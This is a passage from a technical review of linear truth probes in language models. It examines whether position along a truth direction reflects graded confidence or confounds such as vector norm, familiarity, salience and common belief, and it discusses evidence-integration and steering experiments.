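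Vector length can also shift positions along the truth direction if the activations share a large component along it. Suppose true statements project to 63 on average and false ones to 57, with the zero point at 60. Shortening a true statement's vector by 5% lowers its projection from 63 to 59.85, so its position falls from +3 to −0.15. The same change moves a false statement from −3 to −5.85. If unfamiliar names produced slightly shorter vectors, true statements about them would look doubtful and false ones would look more clearly false.

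The model may not use this difference in length. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer read a rescaled copy of the activation:

n(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = ‖x‖ / √d

The activation x has d numbers, and g is a fixed list of learned weights, one for each number. Doubling x also doubles rms(x), so n(x) stays the same. If the activation at position 6 is exactly twice the one at position 3, the next computation gets the same input from both.

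The norm still has an indirect effect, because the layer adds its output to the original activation rather than to the rescaled copy. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles, it turns an activation of norm 10 by 27 degrees and one of norm 20 by 14 degrees. A longer vector therefore changes direction less in later layers, but this doesn't mean it represents more confidence at the current layer.

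Vicidomini checked whether vector length distorts the truth direction. The study uses the main direction along which paired true and false sentences differ, and pairs with larger differences influence it more. Scaling all the differences to the same length and refitting gave nearly the same direction in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with cosines of 0.966 to 0.984. AUROC rose by at most 0.016.

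A few pairs with large differences therefore don't determine the axis. But the check rescaled the differences between activations, not the activations themselves, so it doesn't rule out an effect of vector length on position. The axis could pass the check even if one true statement were at 3 and another at 6 only because their activations had different norms.

Vicidomini also found that magnitude barely separates true from false statements, with an AUROC of 0.543 to 0.560 on three datasets. This magnitude appears to be the distance from the origin in the plane spanned by two directions, not the norm of the whole activation. Even if the full norm couldn't separate true from false at all, with an AUROC of 0.5, it could still stretch positions along the truth direction. In the first example, the true statements at 3 and 6 have the same norms as the false ones at −3 and −6, but differences in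 norm produce all the variation within each group.

To test the effect of vector length directly, researchers could scale every activation to the same norm before subtracting the zero point, then retrain the probe. If position no longer correlated with confidence within either the true or the false statements, vector length was responsible for the earlier correlation.

### Errors that look like correct recall

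Familiarity is harder to rule out. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. They had two models complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, of which Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly.

They then divided the errors by whether the model relied on associations with the person. Their example is Barack Obama, whom training text often mentions together with Chicago. A model might use this association to answer correctly that he studied there, or to answer wrongly that he was born there. An error about someone the model has learned little about may not come from any such association.

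To sort the errors, the researchers prevented the model from using the person's name when it predicted the answer and measured how much its output probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the probabilities changed more than for the average correct answer. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

| Llama-3-8B | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
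|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers about the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Norm at the person's name, relative to correct answers | 1 | About 1 | As low as 0.95 |
| Average cosine between activations in the group, layer 25 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 | About 0.5 |

The last row uses activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Because the prompts have the same wording, these activations stay similar across people when little information about the person reaches that point, and differ more when more does. Associated errors resemble correct answers on both this measure and the norm.

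A probe on these final activations separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. Popularity alone, measured by Wikipedia page views, gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.48 on the same two comparisons. A probe could therefore seem to detect correct answers when it mostly detects whether the model has learned about the person.

These results are good evidence that much of the signal is not truth, but they don't separate familiarity from confidence. The model concentrated its output probability on a few answers for both correct answers and associated errors, and spread it over many for unassociated errors. If the activations encoded confidence, confident mistakes would therefore also look like correct answers. Cheang and colleagues studied answers the model was about to give rather than the positions of statements it had read.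 The norms in the table come from activations at the person's name, so they don't show whether activations at a full stop differ in the same way.

### Famous and obscure athletes

Scaling activations to the same length would not remove every sign of familiarity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured activation dispersion, meaning how evenly activity is spread across the neurons in one layer. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then:

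pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

effective number of active neurons = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The measure is 4 for four equally active neurons and about 1.7 for neurons with activities of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Doubling all the activities changes neither value, so the measure does not depend on vector length.

Brzezinka asked four Polish-language Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 with invented names. Dispersion at the end of the question, before any answer, separated the famous from the obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.971 to 1.000. Brzezinka reported the best layer and the better of two dispersion measures, which inflates the result. But when famous athletes were compared with invented names, the same selection gave an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.984 with the real labels and rarely more than about 0.71 with shuffled labels.

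The smallest and largest models both recognized the famous athletes' names almost perfectly, but they did not always answer correctly. Under the more lenient of two grading schemes, the smallest model got all five sampled answers right for 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 33. Among famous athletes, dispersion did not reliably indicate which answers were right.

Familiarity and confidence also diverged slightly. Brzezinka measured how much the meaning of the five answers varied, using an entropy that is 0 when all of them agree. In the largest model, it averaged 0.26 for famous athletes, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.97 for invented ones. All four models were more consistent about the invented athletes than about the obscure real ones, though they could not have read about the invented ones. Brzezinka did not measure position along a truth direction, so it remains open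 whether position follows dispersion, consistency or neither.

### Fictional places and invented ones

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used truth probes to test the effect of familiarity, comparing two kinds of statements that are neither true nor false. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is fictional, but models have probably read about the place. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses invented names that should be new to any model.

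The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabeled one kind of statement that is neither true nor false as true and trained the probe again. The activations stayed the same, so any change in the probe's boundary depends on where the relabeled statements' activations lie. The researchers measured how far the boundary turned and moved, and how many statements changed sides.

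In the first version of the paper, which covered 16 models, relabeling the invented statements changed the classification of 4.8% of statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medical treatments and 40.6% of word definitions. Relabeling the fictional statements changed 1.1%, 1.3% and 8.2%, respectively. Dies and colleagues concluded that the stability of a model's truth representation depends on familiarity.

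A later version with 21 models gives much weaker support. The table shows the share of correctly accepted true statements that the probe rejected after retraining, calculated from the counts in each version.

| Statements | Invented, first version | Fictional, first version | Invented, later version | Fictional, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Medical treatments | 5.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
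| Word definitions | 46.8% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

In the later version, invented names had a clearly larger effect only for medical treatments, and the result for cities reversed. Group sizes may also have contributed to the original result. The word definitions included 3,500 invented statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones, so after relabeling, most of the statements the probe had to treat as true were invented.

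Other measurements in the paper count against a simple familiarity account. The researchers estimated familiarity as the average probability a model gave to the key words in each statement. With Llama-3-8B, the average for statements about cities was 0.23 for true ones, 0.22 for false ones, 0.16 for fictional ones and 0.02 for invented ones. If activations differed mainly by familiarity, fictional statements would be closer to true ones than invented statements are. But the average distance from true statements was 2.28 for fictional statements and 0.58 for invented ones. These distances average over every dimension, so they don't show where either group lies along the truth direction.

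The figures for true and false statements are nearly equal, but half of these statements are negated. "Surat is not located in India" is false but contains a familiar pairing, which offsets the unfamiliar pairings in affirmative falsehoods. Familiarity could still separate true from false in a dataset with only affirmative sentences.

### Salience

Familiarity is one of many features that could dominate a probe. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues argued that unsupervised probes find whichever suitable feature is most prominent, whether or not it is truth. In contrast-consistent search, for example, the loss is zero whenever one version of a question scores 1 and the other scores 0. If each question comes with a remark that someone called Alice thinks the answer is "Yes" or "No", a probe that detects agreement with Alice achieves zero loss, just like a probe that detects the right answer. When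 Farquhar and colleagues added such opinions, the probes often detected agreement with the opinion instead of the right answer. Extreme scores from those probes would reflect how clearly the model represents Alice's view, not how sure it is of the answer.

Labels solve part of this problem. A mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, so a feature that is equally common in both cancels out. But a feature that is correlated with truth remains in the difference, and the more salient it is, the more it contributes to the direction.

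Suppose true statements score +1 on one axis and false ones −1, while statements score +3 on a second axis if the names in them are closely associated and −3 if they aren't. If 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones contain closely associated names, the averages for true and false statements are (1, 1.8) and (−1, −1.8), and the difference between them is θ = (2, 3.6). A true statement with associated names then has a position of 12.8, and a true one without them has −8.8. The probe is 80% accurate, but association alone determines which side every statement falls on. Logistic regression with a weak penalty would do better here, because the truth axis perfectly separates true statements from false ones.

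In the later version of their paper, Dies and colleagues generated random vectors with roughly the same statistics as real activations, labeled them true and retrained their probes. The mass-mean probe then rejected 40% of the true city statements it had accepted before, 54% of the medical ones and 79% of the word definitions. Their main probe, which is trained to find a wide gap between the groups, rejected only 2% to 5%. They attribute the mass-mean probe's greater vulnerability to its reliance on averages.

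A salient feature can also affect positions when it is unrelated to the labels. If its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with θ and its values have a standard deviation of 5, it spreads positions along θ with a standard deviation of 1. The true statements would then have graded positions that don't reflect confidence.

Marks and Tegmark use salience to explain why the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences sometimes disagree. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", but only the first is true. If truth has strength t and association has strength a, the two directions are (t, a) and (t, −a), and the cosine between them is:

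cos = (t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

The directions are nearly opposite when association is much stronger than truth, at right angles when the two are equally strong, and nearly the same when truth is much stronger. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If truth and association were the only features involved, that value would mean association is about 1.6 times as strong as truth.

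Adding the two directions cancels the association and leaves (2t, 0). In Vicidomini's experiment, the affirmative axis ranked negated statements almost backwards, with an AUROC of 0.079, while the combined direction reached 0.954. Researchers can remove other suspected features the same way, by making each equally common among true and false statements.

### What people commonly believe

Including negated sentences does not separate truth from common belief. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, and nearly everyone would agree with it. Because Marks and Tegmark's curated statements are all uncontroversial, most people believe almost all the true ones and reject almost all the false ones. A direction that measured how many people accept a claim would classify these statements just as well as one that measured truth.

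Positions could also be graded if the direction tracks how widely people accept a claim. A claim that 60% of people accept might then fall near the middle even if the model is certain about it, and a popular misconception such as "Bats are blind" might fall at the true end even if the model reliably rejects it.

Vicidomini's axis separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.795 on ordinary facts and 0.656 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The difference could arise because the axis partly tracks how widely a claim is believed, which would favor the misconceptions over the truth. But the model was small and may have learned many of the misconceptions as true, in which case a direction that encoded its confidence would also do worse on TruthfulQA.

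Common belief is especially hard to separate from confidence because it is probably one of its causes. Models learn from text by people who hold common beliefs, so they will often be most confident about what most people accept. To separate the two, researchers need claims on which the model's answer differs from the popular one.

### Separating the rivals from confidence

Researchers could try to control for familiarity statistically. Suppose that, among true statements, position correlates with confidence at 0.6 and with familiarity at 0.7, and that confidence and familiarity correlate at 0.8. The partial correlation between position and confidence, with familiarity held fixed, is:

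(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.09

The correlation of 0.6 between position and confidence almost disappears after controlling for familiarity, while position still correlates with familiarity at 0.46 after controlling for confidence. How strongly this favors familiarity depends on how well the researcher measured each quantity. If page views measure familiarity accurately but a few sampled answers measure confidence poorly, familiarity will seem to explain more than it does.

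It is safer to choose statements for which the explanations make opposite predictions. These could include a familiar falsehood, such as "Paris is in Japan", and an obscure truth, such as which country a small village is in, provided the model gets it right every time. Such obscure facts are rare but do exist, since Llama-3-8B correctly answered 5% of Cheang and colleagues' questions about the least popular people. Other options are a famous but disputed claim, such as "Richard III ordered the murder of the princes in the Tower", and a popular misconception, such as "Bats are blind". Dies and colleagues list disputed claims among the material they have yet to test.

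| Claim | Graded confidence | Familiarity shifts position | Familiarity stretches position | Common belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar falsehood the model rejects | False end | True end | False end | False end |
| Obscure truth the model is sure of | True end | False end | Middle | Middle |
| Famous claim the model is unsure about | Middle | True end | One end or the other | Middle |
| Popular misconception the model rejects | False end | True end | False end | True end |

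Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern, but no single row separates them all. For instance, familiar falsehoods alone would not reveal stretching, because confidence would also put them at the false end. Obscure truths are the most useful for telling stretching from confidence. If position encodes confidence, a model that is sure of these truths should place them as far toward the true end as famous ones.

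A famous dispute among historians is useful only if the model doesn't strongly favor one side, so the researcher would have to measure the model's confidence first. Each claim also needs a negated version to control for close association between its terms. Repeating the analysis with every activation scaled to the same norm would show how much of the pattern depends on vector length.

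## Whether added evidence shifts position by degrees

Adding evidence to a prompt avoids much of the familiarity problem, because the claim and the names in it stay the same while the reasons to believe it change. If position along a truth direction encodes graded confidence, each clue supporting the claim should move it partway toward the true end. If position encodes a true-or-false verdict, most clues should have no effect, and one should move the claim from the false end to the true end.

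Averages can hide whether claims move gradually or jump. Suppose four claims start at −2, and one jumps to +2 after the first clue, another after the second, and so on. Their average position rises steadily from −2 to −1, 0, 1 and 2, even though no claim was ever between −2 and +2. Researchers therefore need to track each claim separately.

### Beliefs that can be calculated exactly

With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly how confident a model should be, but researchers can calculate the correct probabilities at every step of an artificial sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves among a few hidden states and produces a symbol at each move.

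One of their examples repeats a pattern of three symbols: 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the pattern the process is. If η lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, a new symbol x changes them to:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance that each state produces x and moves to each possible next state. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, gives the total, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

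At the start, each point in the pattern has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The fixed 1 always produces this symbol and the random digit does so half the time, so the symbol is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer now assigns a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the next symbol is 0, the two possibilities become equally likely, because the random digit is 0 only half the time.

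For their main test, Shai and colleagues used a three-state process whose correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They recorded the transformer's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. The decoded beliefs closely reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the center of the triangle. A transformer can therefore hold graded probabilities that a linear readout can recover.

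The choice of layer to probe still matters. In another process, several different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. All the layers combined represented these beliefs well. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed most of this information.

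If a language model stored its confidence in claims linearly, and nothing else in the activation changed with confidence, a truth direction trained only on cases of full certainty would still put a half-believed claim halfway along. But Shai and colleagues fitted their map to intermediate beliefs, as Miao and Ungar fitted their probe to intermediate shares of right answers. Shai and colleagues' result shows that linear, graded beliefs are possible, but not that a truth direction in a language model carries them.

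### A belief that records only the sign of the evidence

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) reports a different arrangement in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The models learned to predict groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, stands for a cause that is either plus or minus. The other two, its children, each match the parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group. The symbols come in random order, so a model may see one or both children before predicting the parent.

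Suppose the children match the parent 80% of the time. One plus child makes the odds 4 to 1 that the parent is plus. A second plus child multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, while a minus child instead brings them back to even. After one or two children, the correct belief can therefore take five values.

| Children seen | Correct probability that the parent is plus | Correct log-odds | Belief coordinate after attention |
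|---|---|---|---|
| Two plus | 0.94 | +2.77 | +1 |
| One plus | 0.80 | +1.39 | +1 |
| One plus, one minus | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One minus | 0.20 | −1.39 | −1 |
| Two minus | 0.06 | −2.77 | −1 |

The last column gives the approximate position along the direction that separates plus from minus, just after attention (the step that moves information between tokens). It has only three values because attention roughly averages the two children. The average of two plus signs is the same as one plus sign, so the position shows which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is.

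The models' outputs do differ between one child and two. Before producing its output, the network divides the activation by a measure of the activation's length. The parts of the activation that identify the two children partly cancel when averaged, which makes the activation shorter. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges the log-odds, and this accounts for most of the increase from one child to two. For pairs of children absent from training, the activation shrank only 67% as much as for familiar pairs, and the log-odds fell short of the correct value.

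In this network, position on the line encodes which way the belief leans, and the vector's length encodes most of its strength. A linear probe that added the two together could not recover the correct belief, because changing plus to minus should change the log-odds by 2.77 with one child and 5.55 with two, whereas a weighted sum of sign and length changes by the same amount in both cases. A researcher who probed this layer would see yes-or-no verdicts, although the network's final probabilities are graded.

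The coordinate may still carry graded information about how reliable each clue is, if not about how many clues there are, because the tokens for a plus child and a minus child were further apart in groups with more reliable children. These networks also have only one working attention layer. A language model with dozens of layers has many more layers that could turn the number of clues into a position.

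### Truth probes with premises in the prompt

Schouten and colleagues tested how truth probes in language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters respond to premises. One of their datasets consists of school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. For this question, the premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter, which supports the hypothesis "December" and contradicts "June". Each premise ends with a statement that it is correct or incorrect.

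The table shows average scores from two mass-mean probes on Llama-2-7B for the hypotheses. The researchers trained one probe on questions without premises and the other on questions with premises stated as correct.

| Premises | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, stated as correct | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Supporting, stated as incorrect | 0.54 | 0.52 |
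| None | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Contradicting, stated as incorrect | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Contradicting, stated as correct | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Even a truth direction found without any context responds to evidence, and the average scores are in a sensible order. But irrelevant text also moved the scores. With the first probe, premises whose characters had been replaced with random ones changed the scores 68% as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed them 79% as much. These figures ignore whether a score rose or fell, so the effects may cancel out in an average, but they would obscure how evidence shifts the score of a single claim.

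On a second dataset, about pictures, the first probe's scores hardly changed when a premise was denied rather than affirmed. Hypotheses supported by their premise, as "The children are wet" is by "Four children are playing in some water", scored 0.60 on average when the premise was stated as correct and 0.61 when it was stated as incorrect. The model can't see the pictures to judge the premise for itself, so the scores probably reflected the subject matter that premise and hypothesis share rather than the evidence.

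These averages do not show whether individual positions move by degrees. The increase from 0.49 to 0.71 could mean that every hypothesis gained 0.22, or that 22 in every 100 jumped from 0 to 1 while the rest did not change. The experiment also did not vary the amount of evidence, because the premises were either present or absent.

Context can also change the scale on which researchers measure position. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context generally increases the separation between true and false statements. If true statements move from +2 to +3 and false ones from −2 to −3, a true claim that started at +2 will seem to have gained support, even if the added text is unrelated to it. Relevant context caused larger changes than random context in most cases, but random context also had an effect.

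### Moving a premise instead of rewriting it

In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations at the end of each affirmed premise toward the false end of the truth direction, without changing the text. They then measured where the hypothesis fell along the same direction.

The probe assigned up to about ten percentage points less probability to hypotheses that followed from the premises, and more probability to those the premises contradicted. If the shift had merely carried over from the premise into later tokens, both kinds of hypothesis would have moved toward the false end. A premise's position along the truth direction therefore has some influence on how the model evaluates what follows, which partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use.

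However, all the shifts were the same size. The same result could occur if the premise conveyed only a true-or-false verdict and the shift changed that verdict in some cases but not others. Telling this apart from a graded effect would require shifts of several sizes and the results for individual hypotheses.

### How outputs respond to evidence

Output probabilities do move by degrees. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what happens when a message proposes an answer to a model that already leans toward another. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. They measured the log-odds of the proposed answer against the correct one before and after the message, and fitted:

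final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the message

In nine models tested on arithmetic, the more support a wrong answer had initially, the more it had after the message, and the relationship was close to a straight line. But the models gave their initial view too little weight. This weight, w, was between 0.20 and 0.65, while an ideal observer would have a w of 1.

For example, if w is 0.4, the message adds 3, and two wrong answers have initial log-odds of −4 and −2, their final log-odds are 1.4 and 2.2. These correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 if only the wrong and the correct answer are possible. An ideal observer who gave the message the same weight would end up at 0.27 and 0.73. If the model always gave the more probable answer, it would adopt both wrong answers, so its replies would look all-or-nothing even though the probabilities behind them are graded.

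Later evidence for the same answer had less effect than earlier evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found a similar pattern for examples in a prompt, with total support growing more slowly than their number. The resulting behavior follows an S-shaped curve. In this made-up case, the log-odds start at −6 and rise by twice the square root of the number of examples:

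| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 | +2 | 0.88 |
| 25 | +4 | 0.98 |

The log-odds rise steadily with the number of examples, but most of the change in probability happens between 4 and 16 examples, which could look like a sudden switch. Truth scores could make a steady change look sudden in the same way.

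Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, varied the amount of evidence. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene, and asked for its probability given 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 16 experimental results. On average, supporting results raised the stated probability and refuting results lowered it.

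However, the updates were too large. The researchers compared each update with how much it should have changed the odds, given how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. The slope is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. It was 0.13 for an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered directly, so its updates were about eight times too large. A version the researchers had trained to give calibrated probabilities reached 0.89, and the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were in between.

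### Failures to add up the evidence

A model's output can change gradually even if the model isn't keeping a running total. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models one letter per turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. A model could solve this by adding one each time the first letter appeared and subtracting one each time the second did.

The researchers estimated how much each letter in the sequence affected the final answer. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than those in the middle, and accuracy was close to chance. When the models reasoned in writing first, they recounted the letters and gave them nearly equal weight. Truth probes usually read the activation at the end of a statement, before any written reasoning, so a claim's position along the truth direction might depend on the latest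 evidence instead of the total evidence.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's current prediction from its weight, meaning how much new evidence it takes to change the belief. An observer who starts with no preference about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. One head in two tosses and 20 in 40 both give 0.5. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51.

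The researchers gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a written record of 64 tosses or a summary of the same counts. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. In six of the models, the researchers compared records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. Four models moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record, one moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary, and one treated the two alike.

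A position along the truth direction might match the probability a model currently assigns to a claim without indicating how much new evidence would change that probability. If the evidence is a series of coin tosses, the steps toward the true end should get smaller as tosses accumulate, because each new toss is a smaller share of the total. Unequal steps are therefore not evidence against graded confidence.

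### Why graded outputs do not settle the question

A graded output doesn't show which part of the activation carries the graded information. In Mohammadpour and Franke's networks, graded log-odds came from a position that took three values and a change in vector length. A language model could likewise combine a true-or-false signal with a separate signal for the amount of evidence.

Kawada and Kellis studied larger models and found a direction in a Llama model's activations that indicated whether the model had judged a proposed answer valid. Moving the activations along this direction had almost no effect on the model's final answer, although the same kind of change did affect a Gemma model. The Llama model's output odds were still graded, so they must have depended mainly on something other than this direction.

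Li and colleagues argue that models estimate the total again from the text whenever they need an answer, rather than storing it. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses in a record of 64 from everything after the record. Llama-3.1-8B kept only 34% of the record's effect on its prediction and 29% of its weight. The last 16 tosses were still visible, and the model had computed their activations with the earlier tosses in view, so those activations evidently did not contain the total. If so, a truth probe could detect graded confidence only if the model had reassessed the evidence by the end of the claim.

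The result also depends on which output a researcher compares with position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of heads as the next toss rose with the share of heads in the 64-toss record, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean a one-for-one change. When the same model was asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, its answer barely changed with the record, with a slope of 0.02, so position could not closely match both outputs.

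The mismatch can also go the other way, with activations containing information that doesn't appear in the output. The medical models that Tayebi Arasteh tested were no better than chance at stating the strength of the evidence for a claim, but a linear probe recovered it from their activations with a median AUROC of 0.718, although much of that signal came from wording, as described earlier.

### The missing experiment

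Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the amount of evidence for a claim and records its position on a truth direction at each step. Tran's frozen probe, which follows answers across conversation turns, responds to pushback rather than to measured amounts of evidence. Three other studies come close to this design.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tracked activations in Llama-3.2-1B as it read random numbers. The first 1,000 numbers were drawn with an average of 300, and later ones with an average of 700. After the switch, the model's predicted average adjusted quickly, but its predictions first became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations for different averages lay along a smooth curve rather than a straight line. If confidence in a claim followed a similar curve, the midpoint of a straight truth direction might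 not correspond to a confidence of 0.5, although the beliefs in this experiment were about the size of a number rather than whether a statement is true.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares activations between successive rounds of feedback. It uses linear probes to predict an ideal assistant's beliefs before and after an update, and the size of the update. Like the probes of Shai and colleagues, these are trained on graded beliefs, so they do not test a direction trained only on true and false statements.

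One of the models that Igoe and colleagues trained comes closest to using true-or-false labels alone. They replaced its word output with a single linear score and trained the model to predict whether each hypothesis was supported. The scores varied smoothly over the tests with 0 to 16 results. But the training changed the model, and the available evidence often left the training hypotheses uncertain. Intermediate scores reduce the training loss in such cases, so the training could have created a gradation that the original model lacked.

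A direct test could use two kinds of urn, one with 70% red balls and the other with 70% blue. The prompt describes draws with replacement from one urn and ends with the claim "The urn is mostly red." If both kinds are equally likely at first, each red ball adds 0.85 to the log-odds of the claim and each blue ball subtracts 0.85. The draws below distinguish confidence from the kind of averaging that Mohammadpour and Franke found.

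| Draws | Correct log-odds | Average clue (red +1, blue −1) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red | +0.85 | +1 | True |
| 4 red | +3.39 | +1 | True |
| 6 red, 2 blue | +3.39 | +0.5 | True |
| 4 red, 4 blue | 0 | 0 | None |

If position encodes graded confidence, the second and third rows should have the same position, closer to the true end than the first. If the model averages the clues, the first two rows should match and the third should be closer to the middle. If position only marks a statement as true or false, the first three rows should all match.

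The order of the draws should vary because models may give too much weight to the last ones. Each set of draws also needs its own reference claims, such as "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Estonia", to correct for context's effect on the scale. Researchers should also record the probability the model gives to "True" when asked about the claim. If that probability doesn't follow the draws, the model may never have formed graded confidence, so an all-or-nothing position along the truth direction would not show that the direction had failed to encode it.

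## What happens when position is changed by set amounts

Adding evidence to a prompt changes the text as well as the position of a claim, so either could cause a change in the model's answer. Steering leaves the text unchanged, as researchers instead add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs and measure how the output changes. Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a premise this way, but all their shifts were the same size.

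A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so researchers steer the model along a direction to test whether it uses that direction. By varying the size of the push, they can also test whether the model uses position by degrees. Suppose a model gives the average false statement a 5% chance of being true and the average true statement a 95% chance, or log-odds of about −3 and +3. If the model uses position as a graded measure of confidence, pushing a false statement a quarter of the way to the average true statement should raise its log-odds to −1.5, or 18%, and pushing it halfway should raise them to 0, or 50%. If the model uses position only to classify statements as true or false, the probability should stay near 5% until the push crosses a threshold, then jump to about 95%.

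### Full-sized pushes

Marks and Tegmark carried out the best-known interventions, on LLaMA-2 models in 2023. To find out which activations to change, they used two prompts that differed in one word, one ending with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and the other with the true claim that Toronto is. They copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "TRUE". Copying had an effect at the city's name, the end of the sentence, and the point where the model gives its answer. They chose the activations at the end of the sentence, over its last word and full stop, because these seemed to represent whether the whole statement was true.

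They then pushed these activations while the models labeled statements about the meanings of Spanish words. For each group of statements, they calculated the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE", which can be called D. The normalized indirect effect for false statements is:

(D for pushed false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

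An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labels pushed false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose D is +0.80 for true statements and −0.60 for false ones, and a push raises the false ones to +0.59. The effect is 1.19 / 1.40 = 0.85. An effect of 0.33 would raise them only to −0.14, so the model would still lean toward "FALSE" on average.

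These are the results for directions trained on statements about cities and their negations:

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly a direction affects the model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements in the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the mass-mean direction's effect on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26.

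Some of the difference between mass-mean and logistic regression may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that the probe it came from would score the average false statement like the average true one. For the mass-mean direction, that push is the whole vector from the false average to the true average. For any other direction, it is the projection of that vector onto the direction, which is shorter. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, the logistic push is half as long as the mass-mean push and moves a statement only a quarter as far along the mass-mean direction. They used only one size for each direction, but trying several would have separated the effect of direction from that of size.

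With a single size and results averaged over statements, the experiment also can't distinguish graded use from a verdict.

### Pushes of different sizes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested two sizes in 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, which makes 48 combinations. They pushed the activation just before a statement's final words, for instance at the end of "The city of Riga is in". They then measured how the log-probability of the correct ending changed, compared with a random ending of the same length. If Δ is the change in log-probability, + and − are pushes toward and away from the true end, and c and r are the correct and random endings, the interaction effect is:

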